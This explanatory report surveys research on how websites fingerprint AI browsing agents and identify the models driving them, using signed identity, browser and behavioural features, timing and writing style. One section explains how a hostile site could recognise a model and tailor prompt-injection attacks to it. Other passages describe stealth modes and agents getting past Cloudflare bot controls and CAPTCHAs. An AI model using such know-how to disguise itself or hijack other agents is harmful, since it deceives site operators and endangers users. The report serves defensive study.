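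Such a credential would be more useful to the shop than a signature from Errand alone, but it depends on the service that confirms the user's identity. Someone who had broken into the cardholder's account could issue a valid permission. And a fraudster has no reason to use an agent with an ID if shops still accept orders without one. Unless shops began to refuse agents without credentials, the proposal would help most with mistakes and disputes between honest people.

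### Who decides which agents get in?

Some websites already refuse agents because of the names they give. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited popular sites in October 2026 with a program that imitated Chrome's connection, changing only the name in the User-Agent line. They compared the results on 4,705 sites that accepted the program as Chrome:

| Name given | Sites that refused it |
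|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |

Many of these refusals are a defence against impostors. Chen and colleagues' program had only borrowed the name Claude-User. When they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 of the pages that had refused their program, it received 77% of them. The real fetcher came from an address on Anthropic's list, which their program could not do. A small developer who honestly declares a new agent may be refused like an impostor, with no address list to prove the agent's identity. The developer could often get more pages by lying about what the agent is. When Chen and colleagues' program called itself Chrome again, 61% of the refusals it had met under AI names disappeared.

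Supporters of signed identity favor it because a developer can publish a key without owning any network addresses. However, a valid signature from an unfamiliar company gives a website little reason to trust that company. Someone still has to decide which companies to allow, and most site owners will not want to examine them one by one.

In practice, site owners may let a few intermediaries decide which agents to admit. Cloudflare and its rival Akamai served 49% of the sites in Chen and colleagues' study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Site owners may have chosen those settings, but they seldom announced them, since 88% of the refusals of AI page fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid them. Cloudflare also employs one of the draft standard's two authors, and it exempts the bots it has verified from its usual challenges. Cloudflare therefore has a large say in which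 agents can use the web, even if it uses that power fairly. The IETF charter requires the working group to avoid bottlenecks and consider the openness of the web, but it leaves the rating of bots' reputations to others.

People also disagree about whether an agent working for one person should have to identify itself. TollBit, which sells AI companies access to websites and would benefit from such a rule, wants it to apply to all non-human visitors. Site owners have their own reasons to want this, since they pay to serve the pages, may earn nothing when no person sees the advertisements, and bear some of the cost of fraudulent orders. Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet's use of its shop, and the case depends partly on whether such agents must identify themselves.

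Perplexity, by contrast, argues that an assistant acts for its user and should have the user's access. If an agent identifies itself, a site can also treat it differently without the user noticing. Chen and colleagues found a major news publisher that gave AI fetchers a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which neither ordinary browsers nor Googlebot received. An assistant could have included the bank's message in its answer. Such cases were rare, with only four sites addressing AI systems in text they withheld from browsers.

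Signatures also raise a privacy problem. Meunier and Major say that a key must not belong to an identifiable individual, and if thousands of customers share Errand's key, a site cannot use it to tell them apart. But when someone runs an agent alone, with a key on a personal website, the key identifies that person. Every site the agent visits would see the same identity, and the sites could combine their records of its visits.

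In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that would let a website admit the bots it wants, and limit how many requests they make, without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect the lone operator from being tracked across sites. It would help the garden shop less, because the shop could confirm that an acceptable agent placed the disputed order but could not learn from the request whose agent it was.

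## Can a website tell one agent product from another?

Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern do not sign their requests, and when one of them runs on a user's own computer, the website has no published address to check them against. The website can still record the information the visitor's browser sends about itself and how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. In 2026, three research groups tested whether such records are enough to identify the agent product. All three reported near-perfect scores, but those scores depend heavily on how the researchers set up the tests.

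Wang and colleagues ran the largest test for FP-Agent, their classifier for browsing agents. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, putting three keyboards in a shopping basket, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. Seven agents made 1,000 trials each. Five ran on the researchers' machines: Browser Use, Comet, Skyvern, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and Atlas Agent, built into OpenAI's Atlas browser. The other two, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, ran on their providers' machines in the cloud. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour.

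With only the browser features, the classifier told the seven agents apart with an F1 of about 0.80. Most of its mistakes occurred because Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude all produced exactly the same browser fingerprint on a Mac. Each drives an ordinary Chromium-based browser, so the site can detect little beyond the Mac itself. Wang and colleagues had tested Atlas Agent only on Macs and the other two on Windows as well, so in the training data this fingerprint came from Atlas Agent most often, and the classifier labeled every visit that had it as Atlas Agent. If Errand used Browser Use on a customer's Mac, the garden shop would have misidentified it as OpenAI's browser.

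The 50 behavioural features worked far better, giving an F1 above 0.99 on their own, whether or not the test included the students. Combining them with the browser features removed the remaining errors.

### How agents type, scroll and click

The seven agents have very different ways of putting text into a form. The times below are averages, in thousandths of a second.

| Visitor | How text enters a field | Gap between keys | Time a key stays down |
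|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Agent | Pastes | – | – |
| Comet | Pastes; on Windows, selects the old text with Ctrl+A first | – | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
| Claude | Fills in the whole text at once; types only when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Types only the last 20 characters of a long text | 9.5 | 11.3 |
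| Students | Mostly type | 120.4 | 97.5 |

No student was nearly as fast as the agents, and the students' timing varied much more. The students also often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent was also recognizable because it sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

Pasting alone is weak evidence of an agent, since people paste too, and browsers and password managers fill in addresses for them. Pointer movement is stronger evidence. When a person moves a mouse, the page receives a continuous stream of positions, usually along a slightly curved path. With all seven agents, the page instead received a single movement event at the spot to be clicked, followed immediately by the click.

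The agents all scrolled in jumps, but the pattern differed between products. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the element they needed, while Atlas Agent, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in several shorter bursts. Browser Use seems to do both. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent that jumps straight to an element has used the page's code to locate it, whereas one that moves in bursts is processing the page screen by screen. This is a guess about how the agents work, and other researchers classify Skyvern as an agent that works from images. Even if the explanation is wrong, the jump is still useful for recognising Skyvern.

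### Where the habits come from

Skyvern and Browser Use are open source, so Wang and colleagues could look up some of these habits in the code. When Skyvern has to enter more than 20 characters, its code inserts all but the last 20 at once, then types those 20 with a gap of 10 milliseconds between keys. If it entered the 27-character delivery address "27 Mill Lane, Upper Wickham" on a shop's page, "27 Mill" would appear in one step, followed by 20 separate keystrokes in a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 9.5 milliseconds, very close to the 10 in the code.

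This habit belongs to the harness, not the model, and some habits may come from the software the harness uses. Skyvern controls the browser through Playwright, a widely used automation program. Playwright's documentation page *Forms* describes a typing command that enters the whole text at once unless the developer asks for one character at a time. Any harness that leaves this setting alone will fill in fields the same way. Skyvern's documentation describes a similar choice between a "type" command, which produces a keystroke for each character, and a "fill" command, which does not, so a developer could change the habit by switching commands.

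An agent's code does not always predict what a website will record. Browser Use's code sets gaps of 18 milliseconds between keystrokes and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page measured gaps of 5.3 milliseconds and holds of 10.2. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued keystrokes while it was busy drawing the page, then processed them in a burst. If so, the figures partly reflect how busy the browser was, and a slower computer might give different ones. Browser Use's code also clears each field before typing in it, which should be a steadier sign of the agent. On the flight form, this produced about twice as many "change" events as the other agents did.

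An operator can also change an agent's habit. For the forum task, Wang and colleagues told the agents to type their reply rather than paste it, and Claude was the only one that switched from filling in text to typing as a result. In this case, one sentence in the prompt would have been enough to make Claude look different to a website.

Habits that come from a harness identify the harness, so they may not distinguish products that share it. Errand is built on Browser Use, so the garden shop could conclude from the 5-millisecond gaps and doubled change events that Browser Use had filled in the form, but not that the customer had used Errand, because a rival product on the same harness would probably type in the same way. None of the three studies compared two products built on the same harness.

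### Adding the connection and the timing of requests

Kang and colleagues combined on-page behaviour with the TLS and HTTP details that sites already use to recognise ordinary bots. They call their recording system MARK. Six agents each went through seven test pages 30 times. The pages used five designs, including three versions of a newsletter sign-up form. Browser Use, Skyvern and Microsoft's AutoGen all ran on GPT-5-mini, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT used their own companies' models. The researchers also recorded 30 people on the same pages and 30 visits from each of three traditional crawlers.

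They published their results in June 2026 and a revised version in November, with new recordings made in October. The table gives the share of sessions that the classifier identified correctly in each version.

| Features used | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 100% | 85.7% |
| TLS and HTTP/2 connection | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 87.6% | 100% |
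| All of them together | 97.1% | 100% |

In June, timing alone identified every session, but a few months later, on the same kind of test, it got about one session in seven wrong. A perfect score on one set of recordings therefore does not show that a feature will stay reliable. Kang and colleagues had warned that an agent's pace could depend on the task, the network and updates to the model. Combining several kinds of evidence gave a result that held up much better, which is a good argument for using them together.

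Some of the behavioural evidence also came from the design of the test. In the June recordings, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the last of the seven pages in all 30 sessions, while the other three agents did not. The researchers think the first three planned their route in advance and dropped the end of it. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so skipping the last page helped identify the agent. Visitors to a shop have no fixed list of pages to open, so the shop would have to find other signs.

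HTTP headers identified some agents very well. Modern browsers add headers beginning with "Sec-Fetch" that describe what a request is for and where it came from. In the June recordings, every request from Browser Use broke the rules for these headers. For example, a request for a picture embedded in a page carried a label meaning that no page had triggered it, which no normal browser would send. Skyvern also stood out because its TLS message usually listed 17 extensions, while the other agents' messages usually listed 16.

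A shop that wants to stop an order has to decide before the session ends. When Kang and colleagues gave the classifier only the first three requests, macro F1 was a little over 0.60. Nearly all of that came from the connection and the headers, because an agent's pace is hard to measure from three requests and the visitor has barely interacted with the page by then. Guessing among so many candidates would score far lower, so the classifier can help a shop decide which visitors to watch, but 0.60 is too low to justify refusing a customer. The researchers suggest putting a harmless page in front of valuable content so that the site can collect more evidence before it decides.

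In the FP-Agent study, the combined classifier needed about a minute to reach its best score, and the classifier that used only behaviour needed about three minutes. An agent that browses, fills a basket and completes a form may well stay that long, but one that opens a single product page and leaves probably will not.

### What happens on a new task

Wang and colleagues checked how much FP-Agent depended on its three tasks by training it on two of them and testing it on the third. With behaviour as the only input, its F1 score fell from above 0.99 to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on the shopping task and 0.63 on the flight booking task. The classifier had partly learned what each agent does on a particular kind of page. For example, Claude typed only in the forum task, so a classifier trained on the other two tasks had no examples of Claude typing.

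With the browser features added, F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, which makes sense because browser features do not depend on the task. However, the agents used the same machines and cloud services for all three tasks, so a classifier could have scored well on the third by recognising a computer from training and naming the agent that had used it. The test therefore shows that browser features carry over to another page, but not to another customer's computer.

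A shop could do better than these figures because it knows its own pages. The garden shop could run the main agents through its checkout, record them, and train a classifier on the exact form that real customers fill in. The training data would then include the task itself, so errors would come only from new agents, new versions and unfamiliar computers.

All these tests were closed-set. FP-Agent has to choose one of its seven agents or "human", so it would give an eighth agent whichever label fits best. Wang and colleagues say that they did not design it to recognise unseen agents, and that each new one must be recorded and added to the training data. They hope that the large differences between agents and people will carry over to other products, which would at least let a site detect that a visitor is an agent without knowing which one. That seems plausible for today's agents, since a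 developer has to work deliberately to make an agent move a pointer the way a person does, but they did not test it.

Agents also change while people study them. Wang and colleagues recorded several browser fingerprints from ChatGPT Agent and could not control when OpenAI updated it. Kang and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on one version of an agent recognises the next.

### How much do the test machines explain?

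On MARK's website, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked alike at the network level in the revised November version of the study, whereas only Claude and Gemini had in the June version. In June, the classifier recognised none of the Gemini sessions from their TLS features, and Kang and colleagues suggested that Claude and Gemini might share a back-end system. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had reached both through developer tools, which leave the developer to supply the browser. If both models drove the same browser on the same machine, their connections would match. The November version similarly notes that the order in which an agent lists its ciphers probably reflects the host machine.

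When an agent runs on the customer's computer, much of its network and browser fingerprint is the customer's own. The students in the FP-Agent study used their own computers, which made them easier to distinguish from the agents, but Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents could well share browser fingerprints in practice. For example, someone who installs the Claude extension in their usual Chrome browser would share a browser fingerprint with the agent.

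With cloud agents, by contrast, the provider chooses the machine and gives every customer much the same one. Two independent studies found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a home computer. A website can use these details as evidence of which product is visiting until the provider changes its equipment.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* measured this difference with six agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. The researchers recorded 1,383 visits to their own websites in January and February 2026, including visits by ordinary automation programs and by people. They then tried to classify the visitors from each kind of evidence separately:

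| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Network address | 0.540 |
| TLS fingerprint | 0.415 |
| Address and TLS together | 0.791 |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.931 |
| All three | 0.993 |

From the IP address and TLS fingerprint together, the classifier identified every cloud agent correctly. It still confused local agents, which shared the researchers' network and often had the same TLS fingerprint as a browser operated by a person. Browser features separated most of these. For example, many of Crawl4AI's queries about browser permissions failed, while Browser Use refused most permissions by default.

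The browser score is much higher than FP-Agent's 0.80, probably in part because this study tested a different mix of agents. It did not include Atlas Agent or Comet, and Skyvern ran in the cloud, where it was the only visitor to use Microsoft Edge. People and local agents used the same machines, so the classifier could not distinguish them by their computers. But there were only two machines, both running Linux, and the researchers acknowledge that other systems might give different results.

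In June, Kang and colleagues found that 39% of the HTTP/2 connections from OpenAI's agent had a JA4 code starting with `t13d2812h2`, and concluded that it was using Firefox. They misread the 28 as the number of extensions, when it is the number of ciphers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports the same unusual combination, 28 ciphers and 12 extensions, for ChatGPT Agent, whose browser identified itself as Chromium. The code was therefore probably characteristic of OpenAI's own set-up, and would have worked well for recognising the agent despite the wrong explanation.

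The studies disagree about how Skyvern moves the mouse. Wang and colleagues saw its pointer jump to each target, as every other agent's did. Kang and colleagues found that Skyvern produced by far the most mouse movement of their six agents and called that movement human-like. Differences in version, settings or test pages may explain the disagreement. A website's record of how Skyvern behaves should therefore include the version and where it was running, and the site should still check that record against fresh visits.

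Some developers try to hide their agents, with mixed success so far. Crawl4AI and Browser Use both offer a stealth mode, but in the tests these modes often made the agent easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported the notifications permission as "default", a value the standard does not allow. Browser Use's cloud service normally sent its visits through home internet addresses, but its stealth mode connected from data centres with poor reputations. The classifier could not distinguish Browser Use's stealth mode from its normal cloud mode by browser features alone. This is the closest any of the studies came to testing two products on one harness, and the result supports the suspicion that the garden shop could identify Browser Use but not Errand.

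### What Cloudflare's free tools stopped

Most site owners will not train a classifier, so Wang and colleagues tested the two free controls that Cloudflare offers against AI bots. One has rules for particular bots, and the other is meant to block all AI crawlers. With these switched on, the seven agents attempted their three tasks again. Only Manus was fully blocked, and the other six finished.

Cloudflare did block some requests linked to three of those six. It blocked ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but those requests came from the providers' servers, and the Claude extension and Comet kept working in the local browser. It also blocked some requests labeled ChatGPT-User, but ChatGPT Agent still completed the tasks. A site owner who saw only the list of blocked requests could easily have believed that the controls had worked.

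Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but the comparison favours it because its developers had trained it on these same agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls have to work on millions of sites without blocking those sites' customers, and the trial did not include Cloudflare's paid products.

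*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* tested a similar pair of free Cloudflare controls and found one reason they miss so much. The controls let curl through when it connected from a university address, even though it identified itself by name. The researchers concluded from their logs that Cloudflare's free bot protection was blocking only traffic from known data centres. It stopped Browser Use's stealth mode, which connected from data-centre addresses. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome ran on the researchers' own machines and, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence in the study, including two kinds of CAPTCHA.

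## Can a website tell which model drives a browsing agent?

The garden shop may recognise Browser Use by the way it fills in a form, but Browser Use can run on models from many companies. To learn that GPT-5.4 chose the trimmer, the shop would have to notice the model's own habits, such as how long it waits before clicking or how far down a page it scrolls. Kang and colleagues gave three of their agents the same model, so that differences between those agents would come from the harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi and colleagues instead ran 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js, so that differences would come from the models.

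Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on live websites. On Wikipedia it answered 600 questions that need facts from several pages, half from the 2WikiMultiHopQA collection and half from FRAMES. On Amazon it looked for products matching 450 descriptions, 300 from WebShop and 150 from DeepShop, and added its choice to the basket without paying. The researchers added a script to every page, as a site's owner could, which recorded clicks, scrolls, keypresses and moves between pages to the nearest millisecond. They left out network addresses, headers and TLS fingerprints, and assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent.

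### From clicks to a name

Lugoloobi and colleagues reduced each session to 41 numbers. Some are counts, such as the number of clicks or pages visited. Others describe the agent's pace. If an agent acts at 0, 4, 6 and 14 seconds, the gaps between its actions are 4, 2 and 8 seconds, with an average of 4.7 and a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 2.5. The rest include how far down the page the agent scrolls, how widely its clicks are spread across the screen, and what share of its keypresses are control keys such as Enter or Tab.

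The classifier that worked best, XGBoost, is built from decision trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, perhaps whether the average gap is over five seconds and then whether most clicks landed on links, and the answers determine how many points it gives to one of the models. The first trees make rough guesses, and each later round of trees corrects some of the errors that remain. The total for model m after K rounds is

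score(m) = f₁,ₘ(x) + f₂,ₘ(x) + … + f_K,ₘ(x)

where x stands for the session's 41 numbers and each f for the points from one tree. The session gets the name of the model with the highest total.

Timing influenced the result most. The top features were how much the gaps between actions varied, the average time between clicks, and the delay before the first action.

### How often the name was right

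The paper's headline score of "up to 96%" is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The introduction describes it as a macro F1, an average over all 14 models, but those averages were actually 0.73 to 0.79. Guessing would score about 0.07.

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | FRAMES | WebShop | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
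| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

GLM-4.6V-Flash had the lowest score of any model, 0.45 on WebShop. The DeepShop scores are the least certain, because that test had only 38 sessions per model.

Most websites would probably do somewhat worse than these averages suggest, because nearly all prominent agent products use GPT, Claude or Gemini. Across the four task sets, the average identification score was 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.75 for all 14 models. Identifying only the model's family raised the average score by just 0.01 to 0.03, so most mistakes were between models from different families.

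The classifier distinguished models by more than how well they performed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES test questions correctly and UI-TARS-1.5-7B only 3%, but the classifier recognised UI-TARS far more easily. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and ease of identification was 0.14, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small group. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents whose models solve equally many problems can reach their solutions in different ways.

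### Does it recognise the model or the pair?

The classifier does little better than guessing in a harness it was not trained on, which is its main weakness. In the test with six models, training on sessions from both Midscene.js and Browser Use brought macro F1 back up to 0.74–0.81, nearly as high as when training and testing in a single harness.

This means that GPT-5.4 leaves traces in both Midscene.js and Browser Use, but the traces differ. The classifier learned a separate pattern for each harness and gave both the same label. It found no habit that GPT-5.4 shows in both, so it is more accurately described as recognising pairs of model and harness.

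This is because the harness determines what the model can see and do. In Midscene.js the models received only screenshots, so they had to scroll to find a button further down the page. Browser Use can read the page's code, so a model using it may find the button without scrolling.

A coding agent's behaviour also depends on its harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the model Kimi, in a harness called OpenHands, kept calling the editing tool without the details the tool needed. Kimi did not make this mistake in another harness, openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. An investigator relying on failed edits to recognise Kimi would have missed it there.

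*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compares how often agents search, inspect, edit, test and submit, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical patterns and 1 bit for completely different ones. Moving a model between harnesses changed its pattern by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, while two differently trained versions of that model in the same harness differed by less than 0.003 bits. This shows that the harness has a large effect, but not that the model has a small one, because two unrelated models would probably differ more than two versions of one model.

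The garden shop would have to identify the harness before the model. Once it knew that Browser Use had filled in the form, it would need recordings of GPT-5.4 and the other candidate models running in Browser Use. Covering five harnesses and 14 models would mean recording 70 pairs. Retraining on all 14 models takes only about three seconds, but the main recordings took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models that the researchers did not run themselves. Less than a third of the training data was nearly enough, so recording less would reduce the cost. A bot-detection company could easily afford this, but few shops would bother.

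### Other tasks, websites and servers

Performance also fell when the agents were doing something new, even in the same harness.

| Training sessions | Test sessions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One task set | The same task set | 0.73–0.79 |
| One task set | The other task set on that website | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both task sets on a website | Either of them | 0.71–0.81 |
| Both task sets on one website | The other website | 0.26–0.30 |

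A site can therefore expect to identify models reasonably well if it trains a classifier on recordings of agents doing several kinds of task on its own pages, but it cannot simply reuse a classifier trained on another site.

One result was far below the average. The classifier recognised Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 of 0.91 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.97 on FRAMES, but when it was trained on either set and tested on the other, its F1 was 0.02 or less. Both sets consist of questions to be answered from Wikipedia, so any lasting habit of the model should have appeared in both. The classifier may have relied on something specific to each batch of recordings, such as server speed at the time.

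The method depends heavily on timing, so differences in server speed could affect it. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by running three open-weight models in Browser Use with two programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other reached a macro F1 of 0.83 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 when trained on both. Without timing features, it still scored 0.70 to 0.73, about twice what guessing among three models would give. Changing the serving software therefore matters much less than changing the harness. However, the researchers did not vary the chip type or server location, and a commercial provider may change either without notice.

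The classifier also needs many events to identify a model accurately. Averaged over the four task sets, macro F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. Each keypress counts as an event, so an agent that types a search and a delivery address one character at a time soon produces dozens.

### Models the classifier has never seen

In these tests, the true model was always one of the classifier's options. That is unlikely to last on a real website, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already released newer models than those in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When the researchers removed one model at a time from the training data, the classifier usually did better than chance at flagging that model's sessions as unfamiliar, but often only slightly. Most AUROC scores were above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

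GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was easy to recognise when it was among the models the classifier was trained on, but when it was left out, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, including 0.38 on WebShop. The classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of models it was trained on.

This can happen because a classifier learns only the differences that help it separate the models in its training data. Suppose that thirteen models differ mainly in their pauses, while Seed-2.0-Lite pauses much like one of them but clicks in different places. A classifier trained on all fourteen learns to use click positions to recognize Seed-2.0-Lite. One trained only on the other thirteen relies on pauses, so it confidently mistakes Seed-2.0-Lite for the model with similar pauses.

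Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could collect sessions that seem unfamiliar and add the new model to its classifier later. But to identify that model, the site's operator would still have to run the likely candidates in the right harness and see which one matched the collected sessions.

### Can an agent disguise its model?

Adding random pauses between actions can disguise an agent's pace, which is the strongest clue to its model. This worked well against a classifier trained on ordinary sessions, and longer pauses worked better. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on sessions with pauses, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agent clicked, how often it followed links and which keys it pressed.

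Telling the agent how to browse had a similar effect. The researchers gave four models in Browser Use a fixed procedure for shopping on Amazon, and macro F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on sessions that followed the procedure raised it to 0.96. Both methods therefore hide the model only until the site obtains similar sessions to train on, which could take a while if the agent's maker keeps the settings secret or changes them often.

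The experiment with instructions also suggests a problem that can arise even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Errand's maker has presumably written its own instructions telling GPT-5.4 how to search and compare products, so Errand may behave differently from the copy of GPT-5.4 in Browser Use that the garden shop recorded.

### Help for attackers or for defenders?

Lugoloobi and colleagues present their method mainly as a danger to people who use agents. Some pages contain instructions meant to divert an agent from its user's task, an attack known as prompt injection. Because models are vulnerable to different instructions, a hostile site that recognised the model could choose an attack known to work on it. The site could show everyone else an ordinary page, so an inspector using another model would find nothing wrong. It could also raise the user's bill by giving an expensive model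 confusing pages that make it do far more work than necessary.

The researchers tested the identification but not the attacks, so the danger depends on how much an attacker would gain from knowing the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a later test, none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with a collection of such attacks would benefit from knowing which model was visiting the site. But the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, so an attacker with one of those could try it on every visiting agent without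 identifying the model.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger support for the warning, using thousands of injections collected from live websites. Attacks from this collection succeeded on at most 4% of tasks when left unchanged. When a program rewrote them in response to each model's reactions, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2. An attacker who knew which models to expect could do this rewriting in advance. On 28% of the tasks, the program succeeded against all seven models, but it tailored the attacks to each one separately, so an attacker would still need to know which model was visiting to choose the right attack.

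Nobody knows whether any site already does this. Chen and colleagues' study of popular sites found very little text meant only for agents, but it could not have detected this because its program opened pages without clicking on anything. A site that waited to see how a visitor behaved would have shown the program the normal version. A hostile site may also have easier ways to identify the model. For example, a visitor that calls itself ChatGPT-User gives a strong hint.

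Defenders can also use the method. If the garden shop learned that a GPT model had placed the disputed order, it would know to ask OpenAI about the records. The same 41 numbers could help the shop link the forty suspicious orders, or notice that a familiar agent product was behaving differently, perhaps because its maker had changed the model.

At its present accuracy, though, the method suits attackers better because they can tolerate many more errors than legitimate sites can. A hostile site that mistakes Claude for Gemini wastes one attack and can try again on the next visitor, while a shop that makes the same mistake may turn away an honest customer or complain to the wrong company. Attackers still need their own recordings of each model in each harness, and they get little data from a visitor that leaves after a few clicks.

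Retraining quickly defeated the disguises, so an agent's maker would be unwise to rely on keeping the model secret. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping web page text away from the part of the system that decides its actions. Those measures would help even if a hostile site had identified the model.

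## Can a model be recognised from the text and code it writes?

Agents write text as well as clicking links and buttons. Errand might leave a delivery note with the order, or email the garden shop when the trimmer is late, and the shop could compare that text with samples from known models. Measuring writing style to work out who wrote something is called stylometry, and people used it on human authors long before language models existed.

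The software begins by turning a text into a vector, which here means a list of counts. It may count words, formatting such as bold type, and short sequences of characters. The three-character sequences in "order", for example, are "ord", "rde" and "der". Suppose the shop counts just three things per 1,000 words, in samples from two models and in a long email from an unknown agent:

| Text | "certainly" | Dash with a space on each side | Bold phrases |
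|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Model B | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| The email | 5 | 2 | 4 |

A common way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, which is 1 when their counts are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The email's similarity is 66 / (6.71 × 10.05) ≈ 0.98 with model A and 27 / (6.71 × 7.35) ≈ 0.55 with model B, so model A is the better match. But a 100-word email would contain "certainly" at most once, so its counts would depend mostly on chance.

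Real systems count thousands of features and usually give more weight to the rare ones. The simplest version multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the feature. A word found in every text gets a weight of zero. A classifier then learns from labelled samples which features best separate the models.

### Telling vendors apart

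In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for random guessing.

That classifier was itself a language model, adapted for the task. A much simpler classifier using only weighted counts of single words and word pairs still reached 85.5% accuracy. Much of the evidence was in vocabulary. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". When the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each reply, accuracy was 88.9%, but shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. When they blanked out the words and left only the formatting, accuracy was 73.1%.

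Rewording the replies reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model paraphrased every reply and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Only summarising lowered it sharply, to 58.1%. But Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text, so an investigator would need to know or guess how a message had been rewritten and prepare training samples in the same way.

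Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, with eight candidate models and only 799 replies from each. Accuracy was 81% on the original text and 72% on full paraphrases. When they also removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the words at the start and end of each reply, accuracy fell to 56%, still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. With only 50 words of this altered text, accuracy was 22 to 27%.

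The kind of writing affected identification as much as the disguise did. A classifier that had not trained on the same set of prompts identified the model behind 95% of replies that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a text. A model has fewer choices to make when it is rewriting a text or filling in a delivery form.

### Current models, and models that write like Claude

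Frontier models can now identify the source of AI-written text without any training samples. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked another model what had written each text, without giving it a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for almost all of them.

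For the other eight companies, the best score was 35%. Many of the errors involved Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from China. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of these two models' texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, and the new model picks up the style along with the skills. Anthropic has accused the makers of Kimi and GLM of distilling Claude. Sun and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a small scale, when two different models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT conversations.
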